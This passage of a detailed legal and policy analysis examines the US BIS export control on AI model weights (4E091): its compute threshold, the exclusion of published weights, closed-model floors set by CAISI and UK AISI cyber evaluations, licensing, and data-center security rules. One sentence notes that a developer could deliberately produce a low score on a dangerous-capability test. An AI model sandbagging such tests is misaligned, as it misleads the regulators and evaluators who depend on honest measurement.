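BIS was concerned with particular abilities, such as cyberattacks and weapons design, but the threshold applied to the total number of training operations, whatever their purpose. In Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of frontier models, listed in its *Data Insights*, Astra ranked first on the general index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. In software engineering, which is closer to hacking, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164.

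Focused training also takes few operations. By the formula, fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of exploit code and vulnerability reports would take 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 0.002% of the threshold. The 30,000-chip cluster would finish in under four minutes. The model might improve a lot or not at all, depending on the quality of the data and what it could already do. Even if it became a much better hacking tool, the developer's total would hardly change.

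Executive Order 14110 set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a narrow model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. BIS did not include this lower threshold in 4E091, and neither the order nor the entry set a similar one for models with cyber skills.

There is little direct evidence on this point. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that on its separate index of cyber ability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. This time lag does not show how much computing either side used. Relating cyber scores to training operations properly would require reliable operation totals for the models that are best at hacking, but most of these are closed and their developers don't publish the totals. Estimating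 the totals from other test scores would bring back the circularity.

### Why count anyway

The main argument for a threshold based on operations is that the alternatives are harder to administer. An exporter has to know whether it needs a license before it sends the file. A developer can add up its operations, and anyone else doing the same sum would get the same result. The result of a test of dangerous ability depends on how hard the testers try, what tools they give the model and how long they let it reason. A legal threshold of 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, for example, would put Astra under the limit at one setting and over it at another. A developer could also deliberately produce a low score. ECRA calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and a count is much easier to defend on those grounds than a hacking test.

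A compute threshold also makes it easy to exempt most developers. Few companies can afford 10^26 operations, and any developer far below the threshold knows it without asking a lawyer. The threshold is therefore a sensible first screen, after which a regulator could assess what the remaining models can do. The EU's rebuttable presumption is closer to this approach than 4E091 was. Under 4E091, a model above the threshold needed a license or an exception unless it was weaker than the best published model, and nobody had to show that the model was dangerous.

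The proxy may also have been unusually poor in 2025. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's modest size to time pressure and the newness of reasoning methods, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale those methods. It cites an estimate that the computing used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that pace, this later phase would soon use as much computing as pre-training, and total computing would have to rise again. The size of the Astra run fits that forecast. 4E091 would have captured the increase because it counted later training along with pre-training.

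That defense works better for the largest models than for the ones just behind them. If training totals keep rising and methods keep improving, the leading laboratories will train models with far more than 10^26 operations, while smaller laboratories will reach the abilities BIS worried about with fewer. BIS would have had to change or replace the threshold fairly often. In the preamble, it promised to consider better measures but set no date or procedure.

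## The exclusion of published weights and of weaker closed models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded some models above 10^26 training operations from 4E091. It left out published weights, private versions of published models if the extra training was limited, and closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one. BIS wrote these exclusions into two notes below the entry.

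### The test for "published"

Under section 734.7(a) of the EAR, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it with no restrictions on passing it on. Examples include making it available in a public library, at an open conference, through a subscription that anyone can buy or on a public website. Technology or software that is sold can still count as published if anyone willing to pay can get a copy.

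Published material is not subject to the EAR at all, so published weights generally do not need a license, even if they are going to a company on the Entity List. An unpublished item does need one in that case, even if it is not on the control list. A private fine-tune or a weaker closed model that 4E091 did not cover remained subject to the rest of the EAR.

Published material is ordinarily not subject to the EAR, but BIS has still controlled some encryption software and some files for 3D-printing firearms after publication. It could have tried a similar exception for weights, but instead it restated the ordinary rule in Note 1 to the entry.

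For an AI model, the weights file itself has to be public. The Chinese company Z.ai opened its GLM-5.2 model to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 but did not publish the weights until 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Z.ai chose the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the files, so GLM-5.2 passes the test easily, though other releases are harder to judge.

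Requiring users to click "I agree" before downloading weights probably doesn't affect whether the exclusion applies, since anyone can click, but the license terms might. Meta's license for its Llama models lets users pass on copies together with the license. It also bans some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. These terms mostly limit use rather than sharing, so Llama probably qualifies for the exclusion. A model whose license forbade users to give copies to anyone else would not qualify, however many people had downloaded it. A law-firm summary of the rule, published on Mondaq in February 2025, also described the exclusion as depending on the license terms.

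*Release to selected researchers.* A developer that sends weights only to people it has approved has not published them, because no one else can get them. If 4E091 covered the model, each copy sent abroad needed a license or a license exception. Section 734.7(a) also covers some material sent to co-authors, reviewers or researchers in preparation for publication. That might help a developer about to release the weights to everyone, but not one that meant to keep them private.

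*Leaked or stolen weights.* Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The model was far too small for 4E091, but a larger one could leak the same way. BIS did not discuss whether leaked weights count as published. Section 734.7(a) depends on whether the public can get the material and does not specify who must have released it, which favors counting a leak on the open internet as publication. Licensing a file that everyone can download would also have little point. But the developer never lifted its restrictions, and it would be odd if a thief could take a model out of US jurisdiction by posting it. Whether or not the leak counts as publication, whoever sent the file abroad would have made an unlicensed export. Weights sold privately to one government are not published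 under any reading of the section.

### Why BIS spared open weights

BIS gave two reasons for excluding published weights. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, so the control would not have covered any open model it knew of. It also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, because open-model developers had used less computing power and lacked the closed laboratories' private methods.

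BIS's policy reason for excluding published weights was that their benefits outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use the weights to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as foreign-language translation, that needed expertise the big laboratories lacked. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models themselves. The weights of a closed model, by contrast, were useful only to the developer, companies that negotiated access, and anyone who stole them.

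BIS relied here on a July 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. The NTIA wrote that closed models' capabilities are currently a good indicator of what open models will be able to do later. The NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of the strongest closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. This approach treats the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks of open weights and to consider action if they grew, but it did not say what level of risk would lead it to act.

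The NTIA also noted that a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sharing confidential data with the developer. It added that the developer then cannot see how people use the model, as it could if they used an API.

### The objection that publication ends control

A US developer that had trained a closed model on 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to one Brazilian company, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Because of the exclusion, it could have published the same weights for the whole world, including China, without applying for a license. BIS openly accepted this result and wrote of allowing developers to publish weights "without a license".

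*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. It compares the rule to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models, makes the same point about safety in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). An open release permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor and ban users, and UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

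This is correct, but it is less clear what BIS should have done about it. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a private model is unlikely to publish it just to avoid a license application, so the exclusion mainly helped developers that wanted to publish anyway. To stop them, BIS would have had to require permission before publication, which American law makes difficult. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are harder to defend as speech because people don't write them and can't read them, but a developer would almost certainly have sued.

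A ban on publishing weights would also have restricted mainly American developers. The strongest open models of 2026 came from China, and BIS could not easily have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

The NTIA offers a partial answer for very large models. It suggests that they are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which matters for legal tools such as takedown requests. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, and few people can run a model that size at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has nearly four times as many parameters, 2.8 trillion according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A government could pressure the companies that host such models, which might slow down a criminal group but would not affect a state with its own data centers.

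### Further training on an open model

Many companies download an open model, train it further on their own data and keep the new weights private. Without a special provision, those weights would have needed a license whenever the combined training reached 10^26 operations. BIS wanted to spare users who fine-tuned an open model with relatively little extra computing, so it gave them an allowance in Note 1.

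Sources give three different versions of the allowance for extra training. The entry itself sets the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a larger quantity, whichever is higher. BIS's preamble gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 10^25 operations or 10%. The entry's figures are correct because the entry is the law. They are also consistent with each other, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly 25% of the 10^26 threshold. The law firm's 10% may come from BIS's separate test for training data generated by another model, which uses that percentage.

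Suppose a company privately adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model trained on 4 × 10^26. If the percentage applies to the open model's own training, the results are as follows.

| Version | Fixed amount | Percentage of 4 × 10^26 | Allowance (the higher) | 5 × 10^25 added in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entry | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25%, or 10^26 | 10^26 | outside 4E091 |
| The preamble | 2 × 10^25 | 25%, or 10^26 | 10^26 | outside 4E091 |
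| Law-firm summary | 10^25 | 10%, or 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | license needed |

A company that followed the law firm's figures would have applied for a license it did not need.

The entry is less clear about what the 25% is a percentage of. BIS wrote "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". Note 2 is the exclusion for weaker closed models, and it depends on an estimate of the operations needed to match the best published model. But the entry also has a second technical note, which defines "operations". If BIS meant that note, the 25% is most naturally read as a share of the operations used to train the open model, as in the table.

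If BIS meant Note 2 itself, whether the company needs a license depends on the estimate. Suppose the open model in the example is the best one published, but its developer trained it inefficiently and others could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A quarter of that is 3.75 × 10^25, so the company's 5 × 10^25 would exceed the allowance and its private version would need a license. To stay within the allowance, the company would need an estimate of at least 2 × 10^26.

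The reference to Note 2 is probably meant literally. In the preamble, BIS called the weaker-model exclusion "Note 2" two sentences after describing the allowance, and a definition of "operations" contains no number to take a quarter of. But measuring against the open model would better fit BIS's stated purpose, and a company in this position would have been wise to ask BIS.

Few companies would have come near the limit. The 30,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would take 24 days at 40% utilization to perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The fine-tuning run on exploit code described earlier takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, so the allowance would cover about ten thousand such runs.

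A company could have trained an open model privately for offensive security work and exported the resulting weights without a license under 4E091. The weights would still have been subject to the EAR, so the company would have had to check the older control list entries for hacking tools and the rules on particular end users.

### The floor under closed models

BIS also reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. In the preamble it described Note 2 as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The note itself used a more complicated test, with these steps:

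1. Identify the most advanced published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many training operations it would take to produce an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Compare that number with the closed model's own training operations. If the closed model used fewer, 4E091 did not apply.

BIS added that the estimate should not fall as methods improved. For example, if matching the best open model takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations this year and a better published method would take 6 × 10^25 next year, the estimate stays at 1.5 × 10^26. A closed model trained on 1.2 × 10^26 operations therefore still needs no license.

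The steps compare amounts of training, although their purpose was to compare ability, and more training does not always produce a more capable model. Suppose the floor is 3 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations with excellent private methods might be better than any published model, yet it would not be controlled. An inefficiently trained model that used 4 × 10^26 might be worse than the best open model and would still need a license. BIS credited closed developers with private methods, so the first case was a realistic possibility.

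The floor also had no effect until it rose above 10^26 operations, since the entry already excluded models trained with less compute. When BIS published the rule, no known open model had been trained with that much, so the exclusion had no immediate effect.

### Who would have measured it

BIS assigned the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute to judge which open model was strongest. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

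A company could classify its own model, but only by relying on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the two bodies; its own test results were not enough. If an opinion had put the floor at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a company whose model had used 1.3 × 10^26 could have concluded that it needed no license under 4E091. If there was no opinion, the company could send BIS a classification request. The note allowed for the possibility that there would be no opinions, since it referred to them with the words "should such opinions have been published".

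The estimate in the second step would have been the hard part. CAISI has published careful comparisons of what models can do, but these do not estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model. Epoch AI's method of estimating training operations from test scores, described earlier, was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, the estimate for a true floor of 1.5 × 10^26 could easily have fallen below 10^26 and exempted nobody.

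### How CAISI compares models

CAISI's work in 2026 shows how the first step might have gone. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a technique from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

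probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results at once, giving each of the five areas equal weight. It converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds on a typical task and GPT-5.5 had about twelve times.

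How far V4 appears to trail closed models depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek and CAISI nearly agree on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, where CAISI measured 90% for V4 and 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 got 44% and Opus 4.6 got 60%.

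CAISI's result is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and a private test is harder to train for. But BIS specified "widely used" benchmarks in Note 2, and a test that only CAISI runs is arguably not widely used. A developer that wanted its closed model exempted could have argued for using the public tests, on which open models look stronger.

An average over several fields can also hide the abilities that worried BIS. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building attacks on known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on that benchmark and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. If most of the benchmarks in an average are science and mathematics tests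 near their ceiling, an open model can appear close to a closed one that is much better at hacking.

### The gap in 2026

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and on cyber tasks it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

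UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of the same two Chinese models with 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, and several longer simulated attacks. The longest simulation it describes, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 computers, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the simulated networks it performed like Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

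The longer simulations are weaker evidence because UK AISI had fewer of them. UK AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month that a major coding leaderboard ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But in a joint test of cyber capabilities, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It finished the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*,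 by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and K3 followed in the summer.

| Open model | Weights published | Overall ability similar to | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on short tasks |
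| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on simulated networks |
| Kimi K3 | after the July 2026 launch | joint test covered cyber only | above GLM-5.2, significantly below the newest closed models |

Moonshot released K3 under a custom license, so the model would have counted as published only if the terms let people share copies freely. Even then, it could not have raised the threshold below which closed models were excluded until its weights came out.

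In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes the cyber results as a shrinking gap between a frontier that companies can control and a "lawless" open one. He has a commercial interest in that contrast, but UK AISI's numbers support his claim that the gap is shrinking. By October, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The gap may have stopped closing, or the two indexes may differ.

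### Which closed models would have dropped out

If BIS had enforced 4E091 and applied the floor by comparing ability, as the preamble described, a Chinese company's publication of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 would have released closed models up to about the level of GPT-5.2 from control. These would have included Grok-3 and Grok 4, the only models that Epoch AI places firmly above 10^26 operations, and Claude Opus 4 if it was above the threshold. Opus 4.6 would have been a close case, since GLM-5.2 matched it on cyber but not on PortBench. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would have stayed under control. K3 might have moved the line forward by a few months, to models from early 2026.

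The wording of Note 2 probably leads to a different result, because it depends on how much training a model like GLM-5.2 needs. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves computing. In the formula from the entry, the active parameters are the ones that count. If Z.ai trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, pre-training took

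6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 7% of the threshold. To reach 10^26, later training would have had to use about thirteen times as much computing as pre-training. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, its pre-training took about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. These rough figures rest on a guess about the data, but only a large error would bring GLM-5.2 near the threshold. The best open models were strong partly because their developers trained them efficiently, and Note 2 assumed the most efficient published methods. The floor would probably have stayed below 10^26, where it exempted no closed model.

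Distillation could have changed that, because BIS's rule on generated data could add the compute used to train a teacher model to the total. If matching K3 required a teacher like Fable 5, from which US agencies say Moonshot took data, the floor might have risen well above 10^26, and the control would have excluded many more closed models. BIS did not explain whether distilling a closed competitor counted as a "published" method.

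Without that adjustment, Grok 4 would still have been a 4E091 item in the summer of 2026, when a company in São Paulo could already download GLM-5.2, almost certainly a stronger model, for free.

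## Who would have needed a license

A company that held weights covered by 4E091 would have needed permission from the US government to send a copy out of the United States, even to its own servers. It could have used License Exception AIA, which involved no application, or applied for a license. Whether it needed a license usually depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spread the rules over several parts of the EAR, some of which conflict.

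### The license requirement and the presumptions

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a license to export, reexport or transfer 4E091 weights to any destination, for reasons of regional stability. BIS described its policy for deciding applications in three different ways.

| Where | Presumption of denial | Presumption of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, on the risks of diversion | every application | none |
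| Preamble, on the new entry | all destinations except the listed ones | listed destinations |
| Section 742.6(b)(14), the regulation itself | end users with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed destinations | none stated |

The regulation's text takes precedence over the preamble. The preamble passage that presumes denial for everyone also cites the wrong paragraph for the policy, 742.6(a)(12), so it may be left over from an earlier draft. Law firms summarizing the rule in early 2025 disagreed about the policy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) described a presumption of denial for weights without mentioning any exception for allies. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) described a presumption of approval for the listed destinations.

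The regulation also uses a different test from the preamble, based on where the company is headquartered rather than where the weights are going. If an Irish company wanted to keep weights in its data center in Brazil, which is not a listed country, BIS would presume denial under the preamble but not under the regulation. The results would be reversed for a Brazilian company with a data center in Dublin.

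The presumption of denial under section 742.6(b)(14) depended only on where the end user was headquartered. An American laboratory that wanted to send weights to its own office in Shanghai therefore needed a license but did not face the presumption. BIS could still have refused the license, and almost certainly would have.

BIS wrote a presumption of approval for the listed destinations into the regulation for chips, but only into the preamble for weights. The difference probably mattered little, because most companies from those countries could use the license exception instead of applying for a license.

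### License Exception AIA

Under section 740.27(a)(3), the recipient of the weights had to be headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in a listed destination. The recipient itself could be located anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements. License Exception ACE, which covers some exports of cybersecurity tools, did not apply to weights.

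A company's nationality therefore mattered more than where it kept the weights. A British company could keep them in Singapore, but a Singaporean, Swiss or Israeli company could not keep them in London.

The wording leaves some doubt about subsidiaries. The exception covered entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered," in a listed destination. Read literally, this would include a Brazilian group's Irish subsidiary if the subsidiary had its own head office in Dublin. But BIS wrote in the preamble that nobody could use the exception for a company whose ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. The review policy supports the preamble, because BIS presumed denial for companies with such parents and it would make little sense to excuse them from applying.

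A company exporting weights under the exception had little paperwork. It had to give the recipient the classification number and keep records, but it did not have to report the export, so BIS might not have known where the copies were unless it asked for the records. For chips, the buyer had to sign a certification about how it would use them, and for very large orders the seller had to send the certification to BIS.

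### The security conditions

BIS took the conditions from supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, a set of guidelines for "validated end users", the data center companies that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. Three paragraphs of the supplement applied to any facility that stored weights under License Exception AIA, even if it was not in the validated end user program.

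Paragraph 14 required the data center's building and systems to meet the security controls that FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, sets for the most sensitive unclassified data. BIS added nine more controls, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which people tried to break into the building. Every year, a FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to attest that the data center met all of these requirements.

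The operator had to treat the weights as belonging to the highest of three federal grades, for information whose loss, alteration or unavailability would do severe harm. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and it had to follow parts of a Defense Department construction manual written for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Some requirements protected the chips more than the weights, such as having a plan in case somebody tried to seize the chips.

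Paragraph 15, on software and networks, required the operator to follow the best practices in an NSA guide to deploying AI systems and to log how people used the model. The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, which would have ruled out ordinary shared cloud storage.

It also had to review every connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, work out how much data each one needed to send out, and limit it to that amount. If the limit would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

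The figures for a real model show how strict this was. The file for GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model described earlier, takes up 1.51 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so

1.51 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 96,000 bytes a second

A closed model of that size would reach the limit at less than one megabit a second. An API that sent 500 people 50 tokens a second each, at four bytes a token, would exceed it. The limit would hardly matter for a customer API, which is already a narrow interface, but it would matter much more for the laboratory's own staff, who could copy the whole file in under three and a half hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. The engineers would have had to work on the weights through a restricted interface.

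Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The operator had to check people with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. It also had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List. BIS did not explain whether military service counted as employment, so the exclusion might have covered a Russian emigrant who had once been a conscript. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company could get access after extra checks on any remaining ties. The operator also had to run a program for detecting insider threats.

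Companies did not have to comply with these three paragraphs until 15 January 2026, eight months after the compliance date for the rest of the weights control. Until then, a laboratory could have used the exception regardless of its security. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before the three paragraphs were due to apply, so no laboratory had to prove that it met them.

It is less clear that BIS meant the conditions to apply in allied countries. In one part of the preamble, BIS described them as protection for models stored in places with "heightened risks of diversion", a description that does not seem to fit London. But section 740.27(a)(3) makes no distinction between destinations, and BIS wrote elsewhere that exporters could not use the exception unless the end user had the measures in place. A data center in London therefore probably had to meet the same standards as one in Abu Dhabi. This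 would have been a bigger obstacle than the license requirement for a European company that wanted its own copy of a model, because few companies outside the cloud industry run data centers to that standard.

### Foreign employees

The waiver for deemed exports let foreign engineers in the United States open the weights without a license if they were "permanent regular employees" of a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed destination, including the United States. Under section 734.20(d)(2) of the EAR, the term covers people employed for at least a year and long-term contractors who work full time and only for the company.

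A summer intern or a visiting academic would usually not qualify for the waiver, and neither would an outside tester with foreign staff. BIS described the waiver more broadly in the preamble, as covering "persons employed by" these companies, but the regulation uses a narrower term.

The waiver depended on the employer, so an employee's nationality made almost no difference. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a laboratory in California could have opened weights that the laboratory could not have sent to Beijing. BIS presumably accepted this because many AI researchers at American companies come from China.

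Iranian citizens without US permanent residence would probably still have needed a license, because the waiver lifted only the regional stability requirement and left the anti-terrorism control in place.

### Weights trained outside the United States

A laboratory in Paris that trains a model in a French data center exports nothing from the United States, so its weights would normally be outside US jurisdiction. BIS changed this with a new foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l). Without such a rule, an American company could have avoided the control by training its models abroad.

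BIS adapted some of its older rules, under which goods from a foreign plant can fall under US control if important equipment in the plant came from American technology. Section 734.9(l) treated a data center as a plant, its chips and servers as "major components" of the plant, and the weights as the goods. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and belonged to one of nine entries for advanced computing hardware, any 4E091 weights they produced were subject to the EAR too.

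Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, but they are generally subject to the EAR because their makers use American software and equipment. US jurisdiction therefore extended from the American technology to the Taiwanese chip, and from the chip to the French weights. The nine entries included even the weaker grade of advanced chips, 3A090.b. Section 734.9(l) did not exempt chips bought before the rule.

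BIS also wrote a note to keep anyone from avoiding the rule by changing the weights slightly and calling the result a new product. Weights stayed under control after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each number with less precision to make the file smaller), even if the developer did this work on uncontrolled chips.

BIS assumed nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. A laboratory that trained only on chips made without US technology would have been outside the rule. BIS noted that being under US jurisdiction did not by itself mean a company needed a license, but the requirement for these weights was worldwide, so the company would have needed a license or an exception to send a copy to another country or give one to another company.

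Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) noted that the controls could apply even to a model that non-Americans had trained entirely in cloud data centers outside the United States.

The main objection is that this claimed too much jurisdiction. If the Paris laboratory had wanted to sell a copy of its weights to a company in Warsaw, it would have needed a license from BIS, which would have presumed denial because Poland was not a listed destination. Both companies would have been in the European Union, and the only US connection would have been the technology used to make the chips.

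International law lets a state regulate conduct abroad to protect its essential security, and the United States relies on this principle for its export controls. Critics of foreign direct product rules in general argue that this justification weakens as the rules cover more ordinary trade, and that some of the rules exceed what US law allows. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that ECRA applies overseas and that section 4817(b), the provision on emerging and foundational technologies, authorizes regulators to extend export jurisdiction to foreign countries.

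In the preamble, however, BIS relied on two other sections of the statute. It said one of them let it regulate items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", but that phrase does not settle whether weights trained in Paris qualify. A foreign laboratory would have had trouble getting a court to decide the question, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

Comparing a data center to a factory is also a stretch. A weights file is the output of a computer, but so is a spreadsheet, and the same reasoning would let the United States claim authority over almost any file that an advanced chip produces. BIS's claim is easier to defend because it covered only a very small class of files, each of which took months of work on thousands of controlled chips. But BIS chose that limit itself and could have written the next rule more broadly.

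The rule would mostly have affected companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the United States. A European or Gulf laboratory that needed more American chips would have had good reason to apply for licenses, while a Chinese laboratory that BIS had already cut off from those chips would have had much less to lose by ignoring the requirement.

### Cloud providers and red flag 28

Red flag 28 warned cloud companies about helping to train a 4E091 model for certain foreign-owned customers. It was only guidance, but it had some legal force because BIS may later treat a company that ignores a red flag as having known about a violation.

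Simpson Thacher advised cloud companies to consider whether they needed to do more to comply, since they could be liable for aiding a customer's violation.

In the preamble, BIS said red flag 28 would help American cloud providers whose customer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company. The red flag itself applied more broadly, to any customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. BIS also encouraged providers with purely domestic customers to check where the weights would go.

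Red flag 28 did not forbid the training, and a customer could lie about its plans for the weights. But the provider would have noticed the job, since a training run of that size uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

BIS was stricter with companies that received chips abroad. Buyers in listed destinations who got chips under License Exception AIA had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside those destinations for training 4E091 models. A Brazilian company could have rented a cluster in Texas, where the provider only had to ask questions, but a provider in Dublin that bought its chips under the exception would have needed BIS's permission to take the same job.

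### Six transactions

The answers below assume that the rule was in force, that the security conditions applied, and that 4E091 covered the model.

| Transaction | Must someone apply for a license? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A US laboratory stores weights in its own data center in London | No | License Exception AIA applies if the data center meets the security conditions |
| The same laboratory stores weights in its own data center in Abu Dhabi | No | License Exception AIA applies on the same conditions |
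| The laboratory licenses its weights to an Indian firm and sends a copy to India | Yes, with a presumption of denial | the firm's headquarters rule out the exception |
| An Indian engineer, permanently employed by the laboratory in California, opens the weights | No | the waiver for permanent regular employees |
| A Chinese laboratory gives another Chinese company weights that it trained in China on controlled chips | Yes, with a presumption of denial | the foreign direct product rule |
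| A US cloud provider trains a model in the United States for the US subsidiary of a Gulf company | No | the weights have not left the country, but red flag 28 applies |

If the London data center had fallen short of the security conditions, the laboratory would have had to apply for a license. Judging by the preamble, BIS would probably have approved the application.

*Abu Dhabi.* The United Arab Emirates is not a listed destination, but the laboratory would not need a license to send the weights there, because it is headquartered in the United States and the country is not in Country Group D:5. It would need a license or validated status to equip the building with chips, because License Exception AIA covered chips only for companies located in listed destinations. With validated status, it could store the model there, run it for customers and fine-tune it with up to 25% of the original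 training operations. It could not train a new 4E091 model there without BIS's permission.

An Indian firm could not avoid the presumption by keeping its copy in London, because its headquarters would still be in India. It could use the model through an API without a license under 4E091.

If the engineer were on a three-month internship in California, the laboratory would need a license to let them see the weights. Section 742.6(b)(14) does not specify how BIS would decide the application. The end user might be the American laboratory or the intern.

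In Simpson Thacher's example, a laboratory in China transfers the weights to another end user in China. This counts as an in-country transfer because the end user changes. Moving the weights between the laboratory's own servers in China would probably not count if it kept using them for the same purpose. Sending them to a subsidiary in Singapore would be a reexport and would need a license. License Exception AIA would not cover any of these cases because the laboratory is headquartered in China.

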